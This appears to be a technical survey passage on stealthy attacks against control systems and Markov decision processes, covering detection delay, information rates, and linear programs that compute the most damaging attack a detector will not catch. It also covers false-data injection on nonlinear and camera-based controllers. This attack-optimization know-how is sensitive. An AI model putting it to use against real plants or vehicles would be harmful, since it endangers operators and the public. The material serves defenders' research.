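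Suppose the next state is the present state plus the executed action plus Gaussian noise, and the attacker shifts the action by 0.1. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the shift reveals 0.005 nats per step, and the controller needs hundreds of steps to notice it. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the same shift reveals 50 nats per step, and the controller can detect it after one step. Conversely, a large change can be undetectable if the original and altered actions have the same effect on the state. A useful definition of stealth must therefore account for the system's dynamics and noise.

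### Detection delay and false alarms

Russo and Proutiere base their definition of stealth on quickest change detection, the theory behind CUSUM. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains that, for a given mean time to a false alarm, no detector has the smallest expected delay for every possible starting time. Lorden therefore judged detectors by their worst-case delay, the largest expected delay over all starting times and all sequences of earlier observations. CUSUM's expected delay is longest when the earlier observations leave its statistic at zero as the attack begins.

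Moshe Pollak later proposed a less pessimistic measure of detection delay, which averages over the earlier records that didn't trigger an alarm and takes the worst case only over starting times. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) notes that Pollak's delay never exceeds Lorden's.

The main result concerns detectors whose mean time to false alarm is at least M steps. For large M, the worst-case delay of any such detector is at least about

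ln(M) / I,

where I is the information rate of the attack. CUSUM reaches this limit asymptotically.

How CUSUM works also explains the formula. In normal operation, the probability that the accumulated log-likelihood ratio climbs from zero to a threshold b before falling back is roughly e⁻ᵇ. False alarms are therefore about eᵇ steps apart, up to a constant factor, and a mean time of M between them requires a threshold of about ln(M). During an attack, the statistic climbs by I per step on average. Veeravalli and Banerjee use Wald's identity to show that it then takes about b/I steps to reach the threshold.

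Lorden proved the lower bound for independent observations, and Lai extended it to dependent ones. *Minimizing Information Leakage of Abrupt Changes in Stochastic Systems* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) gives the conditions for Lai's version. After the change, the average log-likelihood ratio must converge to a constant I. The probability that the accumulated ratio rises well above I per step must also go to zero, whatever happened before the change. Ergodic MDPs, in which the system keeps returning to the same states in stable long-run proportions, satisfy these conditions. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), Lai also derived a lower bound for the conditional average delay, which is a milder measure.

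### The information rate of an attack

In an MDP, each step contributes ln[P^φ(s′ | s, a)/P(s′ | s, a)] to the log-likelihood ratio. When the system is in state s and the controller intends a, the average of this term during an attack is the KL divergence between the attacked and the normal distribution of the next state. Averaging over the states and intended actions that occur in the long run gives

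I(π, φ) = Σ μ(s) π(a | s) D(P^φ(· | s, a) ‖ P(· | s, a)),

where the sum runs over s and a, and μ(s) is the long-run share of time that the attacked system spends in state s. This is the rate that Russo and Proutiere limit to ε in their definition of stealth.

The policy π cancels out of each log-likelihood ratio, but it still affects the information rate because it determines which states the system visits and which actions the attacker has to replace. More generally, *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) notes that the choice of policy affects the delay in detecting a change in an MDP.

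The rate is infinite if the substituted action can lead to a state that the intended action never produces, so a stealthy attacker has to avoid such substitutes. The formula assumes that the controller uses its record of intended actions, unlike the controllers that Santi and colleagues study.

In the machine example, replacing every action gives a rate of

0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511 nats per step.

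If the attacker instead replaces each action with probability 1/4, the next state is good with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the rate is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044 nats per step.

The loss falls from 0.4 to 0.1 per step, a factor of four, while the evidence falls by a factor of more than eleven.

### Harm before the alarm

With a mean time to false alarm of 10,000 steps, ln(M) is 9.21. By the formula ln(M)/I, the controller detects the attack after about 18 steps if the attacker replaces every action, and after about 207 steps if it replaces a quarter of them. The total loss before detection is about 7 in the first case and about 21 in the second, because the milder attack lasts so much longer.

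The formula must fail when an attacker replaces actions rarely enough, because the detector raises an alarm every 10,000 steps on average even without an attack. The formula implies that total harm grows without limit as the share of replaced actions falls, since the loss per step shrinks in proportion to that share but the information rate shrinks roughly with its square.

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study an attacker who knows M and chooses a weaker attack when M is larger. For independent observations, they give conditions under which two older approximations for CUSUM with threshold h become exact in the limit:

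M = (eʰ − h − 1) / D(normal ‖ attack)

delay = (e⁻ʰ + h − 1) / D(attack ‖ normal)

Successive states of the machine are independent, so the formulas apply. They ignore the amount by which the statistic overshoots its threshold, which makes them rougher for strong attacks. With M = 10,000, they give these values:

| Share of actions replaced | Loss per step | Delay by ln(M)/I | Delay by the refined formulas | Total loss (refined) |
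|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.4 | 18 | 14 | 5.6 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.1 | 207 | 111 | 11 |
| 1 in 40 | 0.01 | 17,000 | 2,300 | 23 |
| 1 in 400 | 0.001 | 1.7 million | 8,100 | 8 |

The milder of the first two attacks still does more harm, but about twice as much rather than three times. The total loss peaks at about 23, when the attacker replaces roughly one action in forty. An attacker who replaces one in 400 triggers the alarm only slightly earlier, but also does little damage before then.

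Ramtin and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern. They assume that damage per step is a power of the KL divergence, with an exponent between 0 and 1. Total damage then grows fastest with M when the attacker keeps M × D(normal ‖ attack) close to a constant. For weak attacks on the machine, the exponent is one half, so the peak loss grows like √M. Raising M from 10,000 to a million would increase the peak from 23 to about 230, while the loss from replacing every action would rise only from 5.6 to about 9. An operator who insists on very few false alarms therefore allows patient attackers to do much more damage.

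These delays apply when the controller knows exactly how the machine behaves in normal operation. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* gives a lower bound on the delay for detectors that are given only a class of distributions that normal operation might follow. This bound replaces the information rate with the KL divergence from the attacked distribution to the closest member of the class.

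If the controller knows only that the normal probability of a bad state is at most 15%, the information rate of the one-in-four attack drops from 0.044 to 0.009, and the first-order delay rises from 207 to about 1,020 steps. If the attacker replaced at most one action in eight, no detector could distinguish the result from permitted normal behaviour. An agent that has learned its model from limited data has this kind of uncertainty, which an attacker can exploit to avoid detection.

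### An upper bound that leads to a linear program

To find the best stealthy attack, the attacker minimizes the controller's reward subject to I ≤ ε. Russo and Proutiere describe this problem as hard to solve in general, because φ appears inside the KL divergence as well as in the long-run frequencies. They therefore replace I with an upper bound, which they derive from the log-sum inequality. For positive numbers xᵢ and yᵢ, the inequality is

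(Σ xᵢ) ln(Σ xᵢ / Σ yᵢ) ≤ Σ xᵢ ln(xᵢ / yᵢ).

For each possible next state s′, take one term per substitute action, with x = φ(ā | s, a) P(s′ | s, ā) and y = φ(ā | s, a) P(s′ | s, a). The left side is then the contribution of s′ to the KL divergence. On the right, φ cancels inside the logarithm. Adding up over s′ gives

D(P^φ(· | s, a) ‖ P(· | s, a)) ≤ Σ φ(ā | s, a) D(P(· | s, ā) ‖ P(· | s, a)).

The right side is the evidence that a detector would collect if the steps the attacker altered were labeled. The controller sees only an unlabeled mixture of altered and unaltered steps, which hides part of the evidence. *The Price of Covertness* (2026), which studies a vehicle trying to avoid detection by sensors, uses the same property of KL divergence, that averaging the distributions first generally gives a smaller value than averaging the divergences.

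With the upper bound, every substitution has a fixed price in nats. Let ξ(s, a, ā) be the long-run share of steps on which the system is in state s, the controller intends a and the attacker executes ā. The attacker then solves

minimize Σ ξ(s, a, ā) r(s, a)

subject to Σ ξ(s, a, ā) D(P(· | s, ā) ‖ P(· | s, a)) ≤ ε,

together with linear equations which ensure that the controller follows π and that the system enters each state as often as it leaves it. Both the objective and the constraints are linear in ξ, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve even with many states. Dividing ξ(s, a, ā) by its sum over ā gives the attack φ.

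For discounted rewards, Russo and Proutiere replace the long-run information rate with a discounted sum of KL divergences. They show that this sum approaches the long-run rate as the discount factor approaches 1.

Any attack that satisfies the program's limit is at least as stealthy as required, but the program can be far too conservative. In the machine example, the upper bound is 0.511 nats times the fraction of actions replaced. For the one-in-four attack this gives 0.128, nearly three times the true rate of 0.044. If the attacker's limit is 0.044, the program allows only about one action in twelve to be replaced, for a loss of 0.035 per step, although the one-in-four attack meets the same limit and causes a loss of 0.1.

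The gap widens for weaker attacks. If the attacker replaces one action in forty, the bound is 24 times the true rate. The bound also makes the permitted loss in the program proportional to ε, whereas for small ε the true maximum is proportional to √ε, the same square-root law as in linear systems.

An attacker that cares about the long-run average reward doesn't need the upper bound. The exact information rate is a sum of terms of the form x ln(x/y), where x and y are linear in ξ, so it is convex in ξ. Standard solvers can also minimize a linear objective under a convex limit. The difficulty that Russo and Proutiere describe remains if the reward is discounted but the information rate is not. The two then depend on different frequencies, and requiring both to come from the same attack makes the problem non-convex.

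### Why the best attack is random

Russo and Proutiere prove that their program has an optimal attack that is stationary and randomized, and that deterministic attacks are in general worse. One reason is that a deterministic attack has a fixed information rate, which will usually be above or below the limit ε. By mixing two substitute actions, the attacker can reach the limit exactly. Counting the constraints of the linear program shows that the attacker needs to mix actions for at most one pair of state and intended action.

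The exact rate gives a stronger reason to randomize. A deterministic attacker who replaces actions only when the machine is in the bad state alters one action in six in the long run, causing a loss of 0.067 per step and revealing 0.085 nats per step. Replacing each action with probability 1/6 causes the same loss but reveals only 0.021 nats per step, about a quarter as much. A detector designed for the deterministic rule can focus on the steps that follow a bad state, but it can't identify which steps a random attacker has altered. The upper bound is 0.085 nats per step for both attacks, so the linear program can't distinguish between them.

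An attacker who doesn't know the transition probabilities can use reinforcement learning to find a stealthy attack. Russo and Proutiere suggest either an algorithm that limits the information rate or an ordinary algorithm with a penalty on the log-likelihood ratio. Both must be able to learn random policies. If the attacker doesn't know the likelihood ratio, it can estimate the ratio while it learns the attack, updating the attack more slowly than the estimate. But trial and error on the real system would leave evidence, so the attacker would probably need a simulator or a long period of passive observation first.

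### The least detectable attack, and what a defender can do with it

Russo and Proutiere also reverse the problem. They fix a level ρ and look for the attack with the smallest information rate among those that bring the controller's average reward to ρ or lower. Replacing the exact rate with the upper bound again gives a linear program. A defender can solve it for several policies to compare how much evidence an attacker would have to reveal under each to cause the same loss.

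Suppose the machine has a second setting, which subtracts an extra 0.1 from the reward at each step but makes the next state good with probability 0.98. Its net reward is 0.88 per step, compared with 0.9 for the original setting. To reduce the reward by 0.1 per step, an attacker has to reveal 0.044 nats per step under the original setting and 0.120 under the second. With M = 10,000, the second setting shortens the first-order delay from 207 steps to 77 and reduces the loss before detection from about 21 to 8. However, it earns 0.02 less on every step without an attack. By these figures, it increases the total reward only if such attacks start more often than about once every 650 steps.

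The program based on the upper bound would give 0.128 and 0.265 nats for the two settings. It ranks them correctly here, but is not guaranteed to do so in general. It also overstates the evidence, so an attacker may be able to cause the same loss while revealing much less than the program's minimum. The exact convex problem is therefore safer for a defender to solve.

*On the Detection of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) studies how to choose a policy that helps detection. Given a finite set of candidate models, its polynomial-time algorithm decides whether some policy can identify the true model with certainty in the long run, and finds such a policy if one exists. In their study of information leakage, Russo and Proutiere consider the opposite problem, where a controller tries to hide a change in the system from an eavesdropper. If the eavesdropper sees both states and actions, the policy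 that leaks the least information can be found by solving a linear program.

In both problems, the possible models are fixed in advance. An attacker on the control channel can instead choose its attack after learning the policy, so a defender would need the policy that does best against the attacker's best response. Russo and Proutiere leave this max-min problem to future work.

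## Markov decision processes when the controller sees only the states

Russo and Proutiere's information rate assumes that the controller checks the system's response against its own record of intended actions. Santi and colleagues instead study a controller that tests only the sequence of states and learns its average reward only at the end. The actuator is supposed to follow a policy π*, but it may follow another policy π. The reward r(s, a) depends on the action a that the actuator actually executes. The attacker tries to minimize the long-run average reward without being detected.

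The theory covers systems that keep returning to every state, whatever fixed policy the actuator follows. It considers only stationary policies, which use the same action probabilities on every visit to a state. This restriction does not put the attacker at a disadvantage, because for any policy that changes over time, some stationary policy has the same long-run frequencies of states and executed actions, and therefore the same average reward. A stationary policy also avoids patterns in time that a detector could pick up, such as acting differently on odd and even steps.

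### When a departure leaves no trace

If the actuator follows π, the system moves from s to s′ with probability

P_π(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), summed over the actions a.

Santi and colleagues prove that the departure is perfectly undetectable over an infinite horizon exactly when P_π(s, s′) equals its normal value for every pair of states.

Suppose the attack changes none of these probabilities. The probability of a record s₁, s₂, …, sₙ is the probability of starting in s₁ times the probability of each move. Each record therefore has the same probability with and without the attack. The total variation distance is zero for records of any length, and no detector can do better than chance.

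Now suppose that one transition probability differs, say 0.7 instead of 0.8 for the move from s to s′. As the system keeps returning to s, the share of visits that lead to s′ converges to 0.7 under attack and to 0.8 in normal operation. If the controller raises an alarm when the share is below 0.75, both error probabilities go to zero as the record grows.

With an unlimited record, the smallest sum of the two errors is therefore either 1 or 0. Santi and colleagues label these cases inconsistently, since a perfectly undetectable attack is 0-covert by their definition but 1-covert in their theorem.

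### The largest loss without a trace

Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the attacker changes the probability of action a in a given state. The changes must sum to zero, and they must leave the next state's distribution alone:

Σ Δ(a) P(s′ | s, a) = 0 for every s′.

Santi and colleagues collect these conditions in a matrix C with one column per action, containing the action's next-state probabilities followed by a 1. The conditions then become CΔ = 0, so Δ lies in the null space of C. If the rank of C (its number of linearly independent columns) equals the number of actions, the only solution is Δ = 0, and the attacker can't change anything in that state undetected. This can't happen in a state with more available actions than the system has states, because the rank of C is at most the number of states. The row of ones doesn't raise this limit, since the next-state probabilities already sum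 to 1.

To do the most harm, the attacker solves a linear program in each state:

minimize Σ Δ(a) r(s, a)

subject to CΔ = 0 and 0 ≤ π*(a | s) + Δ(a) ≤ 1 for every a.

The states can be treated separately because the attack doesn't change how often the system visits each of them. The long-run loss is the average of the states' losses per visit, weighted by the share of time the system spends in each state.

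One of Santi and colleagues' examples has three actions, here called A, B and C, and two possible next states:

| Action | Probability of state 1 next | Probability of state 2 next | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |

The controller always prescribes A. The constraints force Δ(B) = 0 and Δ(C) = −Δ(A), so the attacker can only move probability from A to C, and the linear program moves all of it. Each visit to this state then lowers the controller's reward by 1, and the change cannot be detected from the states. If the system spends 30% of its time in this state, the average reward falls by 0.3 per step for as long as the attack lasts.

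The attacker's freedom depends on the limits on each probability as well as on the rank. The matrix here has rank 2 whichever action the controller prescribes, so its null space always has one dimension. Santi and colleagues measure the attacker's freedom by this dimension, but if the controller always prescribes B, the attacker has no freedom. It would have to lower the probability of A or C, and both are already zero. An operator should solve the linear program, because checking only the rank can lead them to infer a weakness that doesn't exist.

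The attacker can also imitate the prescribed action by mixing other actions, even if no single one has the same next-state distribution. Suppose that actions called High, Middle and Low lead to a good state with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If the controller prescribes Middle, the attacker can choose High or Low with equal probability, and the good state still follows half the time. If the reward is 4 for Middle and 2 for the others, this reduces the reward by 2 per visit. A controller that always prescribes the same action in a state is safe there only if no mixture of the other actions has the same next-state distribution, or if every such mixture yields at least as much reward.

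### Why hidden harm is possible here

In Russo and Proutiere's model, an attack with zero information rate does no harm because the controller computes its reward from the state and the intended action, and the attack leaves the long-run distribution of both unchanged. Santi and colleagues let the reward depend on the executed action, so an altered action can yield less reward without changing where the system goes next.

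The two results therefore rest on different assumptions about what the reward measures, but they are mathematically consistent. The linear-systems result that strict stealth does no damage similarly depends on counting only prediction error as damage. Which model of the reward fits a real plant depends on whether the plant's costs include things the measured state leaves out, such as fuel or wear.

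### How quickly a detectable departure shows up

Many attackers will accept some risk of detection in return for more damage. The controller then sees a Markov chain whose transition probabilities differ from the normal ones. Let θ be the table of long-run frequencies with which a chain makes each move, τ(s) the share of time it spends in s, and P(s, s′) its transition probabilities. Santi and colleagues measure the difference between two chains by

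D_K(θ₁, θ₂) = Σ τ₁(s) P₁(s, s′) ln [P₁(s, s′)/P₂(s, s′)], summed over s and s′.

This is the average log-likelihood ratio per step, here in nats, when the data come from chain 1.

If the controller knows the attack it is looking for, it only has to count how often each move occurs. Let θ̂ be the table of observed frequencies. The log-likelihood ratio of normal operation to attack, per step, is

D_K(θ̂, θ_attack) − D_K(θ̂, θ_normal),

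and the controller reports an attack when this falls to a threshold or below it.

The error probabilities follow from large deviation theory, which deals with rare events. After n steps, a chain with true table θ produces an observed table close to ν with probability of about exp(−n · D_K(ν, θ)). Any table on the alarm side of the threshold can cause a false alarm, but for large n nearly all false alarms come from the most probable one. The exponent for false alarms is therefore the smallest D_K(ν, θ_normal) on the alarm side, and the exponent for missed detections is the smallest D_K(ν, θ_attack) on the other side. Moving the threshold makes one error probability fall faster as n grows and the other more slowly.

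The Chernoff-Stein lemma describes one end of this trade-off, where the controller only requires false alarms to stay below a fixed level. For Markov chains, the exponent for missed detections is then D_K(θ_normal, θ_attack).

A detector achieves this exponent by raising an alarm on every record except those typical of normal operation, and Santi and colleagues prove that no detector can achieve a better one. To keep false alarms rare, any detector must let a large share of these typical records pass without an alarm, and the probability that an attack produces one of the records in that share decays with the same exponent.

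To calculate numbers for the three-action example, suppose that the system returns from state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.5, whatever the actuator does. The controller prescribes A in state 1, but the actuator always executes B.

| Requirement | Exponent for false alarms | Exponent for missed detections |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms stay below a fixed level | – | 0.138 |
| Missed detections stay below a fixed level | 0.112 | – |
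| Both fall at the same rate | 0.031 | 0.031 |

If the controller's two error probabilities must fall at the same exponential rate, that rate is thus less than a quarter of the exponent in the Chernoff-Stein lemma.

### Detecting an attack the controller doesn't know

Usually the controller knows only how the system behaves normally. Santi and colleagues adapt a test by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, which raises an alarm when

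D_K(θ̂, θ_normal) ≥ η.

The test's false alarm probability decays at rate η, regardless of the attack. No other test whose false alarm probability decays at least this fast has a better exponent for missed detections against any attack.

That exponent can still be zero. If D_K(θ_attack, θ_normal) is below η, the observed table settles in the region where the test raises no alarm, and the controller misses the attack however long it lasts. With η = 0.01, an actuator that executes B on one visit in five produces a divergence of only 0.007. It can execute C on the other four visits without adding any evidence. The loss is then 1.2 per visit, compared with 1 for an attack that leaves no trace. Santi and colleagues split the attacker's gain in this way and formulate the problem of finding the largest loss for given error exponents, but don't give a method for solving it.

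The controller can catch weaker attacks by lowering the threshold η as the record grows. For a false-alarm probability β, a common choice is η = −ln(β)/n. Zhang and Paschalidis (2017), in *Statistical Anomaly Detection via Composite Hypothesis Testing for Markov Models*, find that this choice controls false alarms poorly, especially in short records. They instead set the threshold by simulating the distribution that the test statistic approaches as the record grows.

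When every move between N states is possible, 2n times the test statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with N(N − 1) degrees of freedom. The simple formula is accurate for long records when there are two states. With four states and β = 5%, however, it gives a threshold of 3.0/n instead of the correct 10.5/n, so the controller would get a false alarm about 92% of the time.

There are also results on how long the record has to be. If the controller knows both the normal and the attacked chain, it can use Watanabe and Hayashi (2014), in *Finite-length Analysis on Tail probability for Markov Chain*, who bound the smallest achievable error at a finite length from above and below. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain*, assume that it knows only the normal chain. Their test first checks that the system has visited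 each state about as often as expected, and then checks the moves out of each state separately. To detect a change of size ε in the next-state distribution of at least one state, it needs roughly

(1/p) × max(√N/ε², t)

steps, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Here p is the share of time that the normal chain spends in its rarest state, and t is the number of steps it takes to nearly forget where it started. With 100 states, p = 0.001, ε = 0.1 and a moderate t, this is about a million steps. For some chains, no test can do much better.

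Rare states delay detection because the controller has to wait for the system to visit them. An attacker who alters actions only in a rare state goes undetected for a long time, but does harm only on those visits. *Identity testing of reversible Markov chains* (2021) describes testing in the Markov case as far from settled, and *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) develops tests in which the data observed so far determine when to stop.

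### What a record of intended actions adds

By the data processing inequality, applying a function to the data cannot increase the KL divergence between two distributions. Deleting the intended actions from a record is such a function, so the states alone never contain more evidence than the states and intended actions together. This holds whichever distribution comes first in the divergence.

If the policy is deterministic, a record of intended actions adds nothing to the state sequence, because the controller can work out each intended action from the state. The record becomes valuable when the policy is random. Suppose that in every state the controller chooses High or Low with equal probability, and each now earns 4, but the attacked actuator always executes Middle, which earns 2. The good state follows half the time with or without the attack, so the controller loses 2 per step while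 the state sequence contains no evidence of the attack.

A controller that also recorded its commands would find that the good state follows High 50% of the time instead of 90%, and Low 50% of the time instead of 10%. This gives 0.511 nats of evidence per step, enough to detect the attack in about 18 steps if false alarms are 10,000 steps apart on average.

To stay perfectly undetectable in the fuller record, an attack must preserve the next-state distribution after each intended action separately. Replacing A with C does this, and so does replacing a prescribed Middle with a coin toss between High and Low. No mixture of other actions can reproduce the next-state distribution of High or Low. So if a controller needs a 50% chance of the good state and the rewards are similar, it is safer to choose between High and Low by its own coin toss and record the result than to prescribe Middle. To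 detect the replacement of A with C, the controller needs another kind of measurement, such as the reward or a power meter on the actuator.

### Hidden rewards and a known model

The guarantee that an attack is perfectly undetectable no longer holds once the controller learns its average reward. The controller knows the model, so it can calculate what π* should have earned. If π* always prescribes A and the rewards are fixed, the sequence of states determines the exact total reward, and any shortfall proves that something went wrong.

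Noisy rewards delay this discovery. Suppose the reward on each visit has a standard deviation of 1 and the actuator replaces A with C on 1% of visits. After 10,000 visits, the expected shortfall is 100, no larger than the standard deviation of the total reward. After 100,000 visits, the shortfall is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 316, so the controller would have good reason to suspect an attack. The delay in Santi and colleagues' model helps an attacker who only needs to stay hidden until, for example, the quarterly energy bill arrives.

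If the system supplies rewards at every step, the controller can include them in its test. Russo and Proutiere allow for this, but require the rewards to be random. With fixed rewards, a single reward of 4 where the controller expected 5 would expose the attack, and the information rate would be infinite.

The assumption that both sides know the transition probabilities also matters. If C actually leads to state 1 with probability 0.79, each replacement of A provides about 0.0003 nats of evidence, or 1 nat in roughly 3,200 visits. A small error in the attacker's model therefore makes an attack that was meant to be undetectable detectable in the long run. But the controller can use this evidence only if it knows the normal probability of 0.8 precisely. An estimate from 1,600 earlier visits would have a standard error of 0.01, as large as the difference the controller has to detect.

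A controller that sees its rewards may not need the transition probabilities. Rani and Franceschetti study an agent that has learned only the value of each action in each state, meaning the discounted reward it expects from then on. For each state and action, the agent compares this value with the reward it receives plus the discounted value of the next state, and averages the difference over many visits. If the learned values are off by at most e, the average can reach (1 + γ)e without an attack, where γ is the discount factor, so the agent raises an alarm only above that level.

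Rani and Franceschetti prove their guarantees for an attacker who falsifies the states, but the same calculation applies when an attacker replaces A with C. The replacement shifts the average by 1, and with enough visits the agent is certain to detect the attack if e is below 1/[2(1 + γ)], or about 0.26 for γ = 0.95. An agent with fairly accurate values and visible rewards can therefore detect an attack that a controller with a perfect model can't detect from the states alone.

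### Judging a policy by its neighbours

An attacker who wants to stay hidden for long has to choose a policy close to π*, as measured by D_K. Santi and colleagues therefore advise operators to consider how much harm the policies near π* would do, as well as the reward π* earns. A policy with a slightly lower reward can be the better choice if the policies near it would do less harm.

Suppose the rewards for A, B and C are 5, 4.5 and 2, and the next state doesn't affect later rewards. A controller that prescribes A earns 5 normally, but 2 if the actuator secretly executes C. If it prescribes B, it earns 4.5, and a perfectly undetectable attack can't reduce that. B is the better choice if the controller expects such an attack more than one-sixth of the time. An attacker willing to leave some evidence could also lower the reward from B, so a full comparison has to include the policies within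 the divergence the detector tolerates. *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) shows more generally that a supervisor can choose a reference policy that makes harmful departures easier to distinguish.

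## Short attacks and nonlinear systems

An attack with a constant information rate ε reveals nε nats in n steps, which grows without limit. If the attacked system settles into stable long-run behaviour, the best detector's two error probabilities both go to zero, however small ε is. But an attacker may stop after 50 steps, or need only 50 steps to crash a vehicle. Detection then depends on the total evidence up to that point.

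The long-run information rate can make an attack seem harder or easier to detect than it is. An attack that reveals 10 nats in its first few steps and nothing afterwards has a rate of zero, although a good detector could easily catch it. The Gaussian reading that shifts by a fifth of a standard deviation has a positive rate, but even the best detector is unreliable after 100 readings.

### From nats to error probabilities

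Total variation distance gives the smallest sum of the two errors exactly, while KL divergence only limits it. Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, use Pinsker's inequality, by which the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, use a second limit, √(1 − exp(−KL)), which stays below 1 for any finite amount of evidence. For the Gaussian reading, the two limits compare with the true distance as follows:

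| Readings | Total KL (nats) | True total variation distance | √(KL/2) | √(1 − exp(−KL)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 400 | 8 | 0.95 | no limit | 0.9998 |

After 100 readings, the second limit allows a distance of up to 0.93. At that distance, the error sum would be 0.07, whereas the true sum is 0.32.

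The limits are loose because they have to hold for every attack that reveals the same number of nats. Two invented attacks, each revealing 2 nats in total, show how much the total variation distance can vary. The first always produces a record from a set that normal operation reaches in 13.5% of runs, and the distance is 0.865. In the second, the attacker does nothing in nine runs out of ten, and in the tenth attacks so crudely that normal operation would produce the resulting kind of record only about once in 12 billion runs. For this attack, the distance is only 0.10.

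A low KL divergence therefore guarantees that an attack is hard to detect, but an attack with a high KL divergence may also be hard to detect. An attacker who limits the attack's KL divergence may be more cautious than necessary.

### The square-root law

Suppose that an attacker on a linear system with one output allows itself c nats in total and spreads them evenly over n steps. The information rate is then c/n. By the bound of Bai and colleagues, the added prediction error per step is at most about 2√(c/n), in units of the innovation's normal variance. Over the whole attack this adds up to

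n × 2√(c/n) = 2√(cn).

Bai and colleagues state their bound for long-run averages, but the derivation also works for n steps because the normal innovations are independent and their evidence adds up. The formula is an approximation for small c/n. The next term in the expansion adds 4c/3 to the total, whatever the length of the attack.

With c = 0.01, no detector can beat guessing by more than 0.071. The added error can total about 2 over 100 steps and about 20 over 10,000 steps. A longer attack can therefore add more error in total, but the error per step has to fall from about 0.02 to about 0.002.

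The square root comes from fluctuations in the noise. In normal operation, the sum of n squared innovations, scaled to unit variance, has a standard deviation of √(2n). The attacker adds 2√(cn) to this sum, which is √(2c) standard deviations for any n, or 0.14 for c = 0.01.

A deterministic attack, which only shifts the means of the innovations, adds just 2c to the total squared error, however long it lasts. It is more effective if harm accumulates in proportion to the shift itself, as when a steady push moves a vehicle sideways. If the vehicle's position is the sum of independent disturbances of unit variance, an attack limited to c nats can displace it by √(2cn) over n steps. Without an attack, the position has a standard deviation of √n, so the displacement is again √(2c) standard deviations.

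A similar result in information theory is the square-root law of covert communication. A sender who wants to hide that it is transmitting can send only on the order of √n bits in n uses of a noisy channel. With Gaussian noise, a Gaussian signal whose power is P times that of the noise gives an observer ½[P − ln(1 + P)] nats of evidence per use, which matches the expression in the bound of Bai and colleagues with m = 1 + P. To keep the total evidence fixed as n grows, the sender has to reduce P in proportion to 1/√n. The sender's task is harder than the attacker's in one respect, because a receiver has to decode the signal, whereas an attacker only has to cause a disturbance.

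The law doesn't apply to harm that can't be detected. If an actuator replaces an action with one that yields less reward but has the same effect on the state, as in Santi and colleagues' example, the loss grows in proportion to n. The same happens if the controller knows its normal noise variance only to within 1%, because the attacker can then keep the variance 1% higher indefinitely.

### Stealth that lasts, and the sensor access it needs

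In *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, Khazraei and Pajic (2023) define stealth more strictly than a limit on the rate does. They call an attack ε-stealthy if, at every time, no detector's probability of catching the attack exceeds its false-alarm probability by more than ε. The total variation distance between the distributions of the whole record with and without the attack is therefore at most ε, however long the record gets.

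An attack meets the definition if its total KL divergence never exceeds ln[1/(1 − ε²)]. For ε = 0.5, the limit is 0.29 nats, which allows 14 of the Gaussian readings. The exact calculation allows 45 readings.

Khazraei and Pajic study systems in which the next state is f(x, u) plus Gaussian noise and the measurement is h(x) plus Gaussian noise, where f and h can be nonlinear. Their attacker can falsify all the sensor readings. It keeps a hidden offset s and reports the readings that the sensors would give if the state were x − s. At each step it updates the offset by

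s(t+1) = f(x, u) − f(x − s, u).

The false state x − s then follows the system's normal equations, and the controller steers it as if it were real. The only irregularity is the small jump when the attacker introduces the offset.

An attacker who knows f, h, the state and the controller's commands can cause arbitrarily large deviations with arbitrarily small ε under two conditions:

- With the controller running, any two runs that receive the same noise converge exponentially fast, even if they start in different states.
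- Without feedback, some arbitrarily small change in the starting state leads to an arbitrarily large difference later, even if the inputs are the same.

The first condition keeps the false state close to the path the system would have taken without an attack. The second lets the offset grow without limit, and the real deviation grows with it. Khazraei and Pajic prove that the total evidence stays below a constant times the square of the initial offset. The attacker can therefore make the evidence as small as desired by starting with a smaller offset and waiting longer for the deviation to grow. Their lemma misprints the KL divergence between two Gaussians, but the bound still holds because the proof uses twice the correct value.

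For example, let the state follow x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), where the noise w has standard deviation 1 and the controller keeps the state near zero. An initial offset of 0.01 grows to 91 in 50 steps. Introducing the offset reveals at most 0.00005 nats, and later steps add nothing because the false state follows the normal equations. For a linear system, the attacker needs to know only how the state evolves without input and how the sensors read it. Any linear plant that needs its controller to stay stable is vulnerable in this way.

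In a nonlinear system, an attacker who has to estimate the state can still cause arbitrarily large deviations under somewhat stronger conditions, but Khazraei and Pajic's bound on the evidence then grows at every step, because estimation errors make the false readings slightly wrong. The attack may still succeed before there is enough evidence to detect it reliably. If the errors add 0.001 nats of evidence per step and the offset grows by 20% per step, the offset rises from 0.01 to 100 in 51 steps. The evidence then totals about 0.05 nats, so no detector's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by more than 0.16.

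Khazraei and colleagues extend the analysis to controllers that use a neural network to estimate the state from camera images. The attacker replaces each image with the one the camera would have taken from the false position. For a lane-keeping car, this can mean shifting the image sideways.

Their theorem guarantees success only with the probability that normal operation would have stayed within set limits for as long as the attack takes. The attack is shorter on a plant that diverges faster without feedback, which raises this probability. A controller that returns the system to its target faster also makes the theorem's conditions easier to meet, so better control can make the attack easier to hide. But these conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so a slow controller may still be vulnerable.

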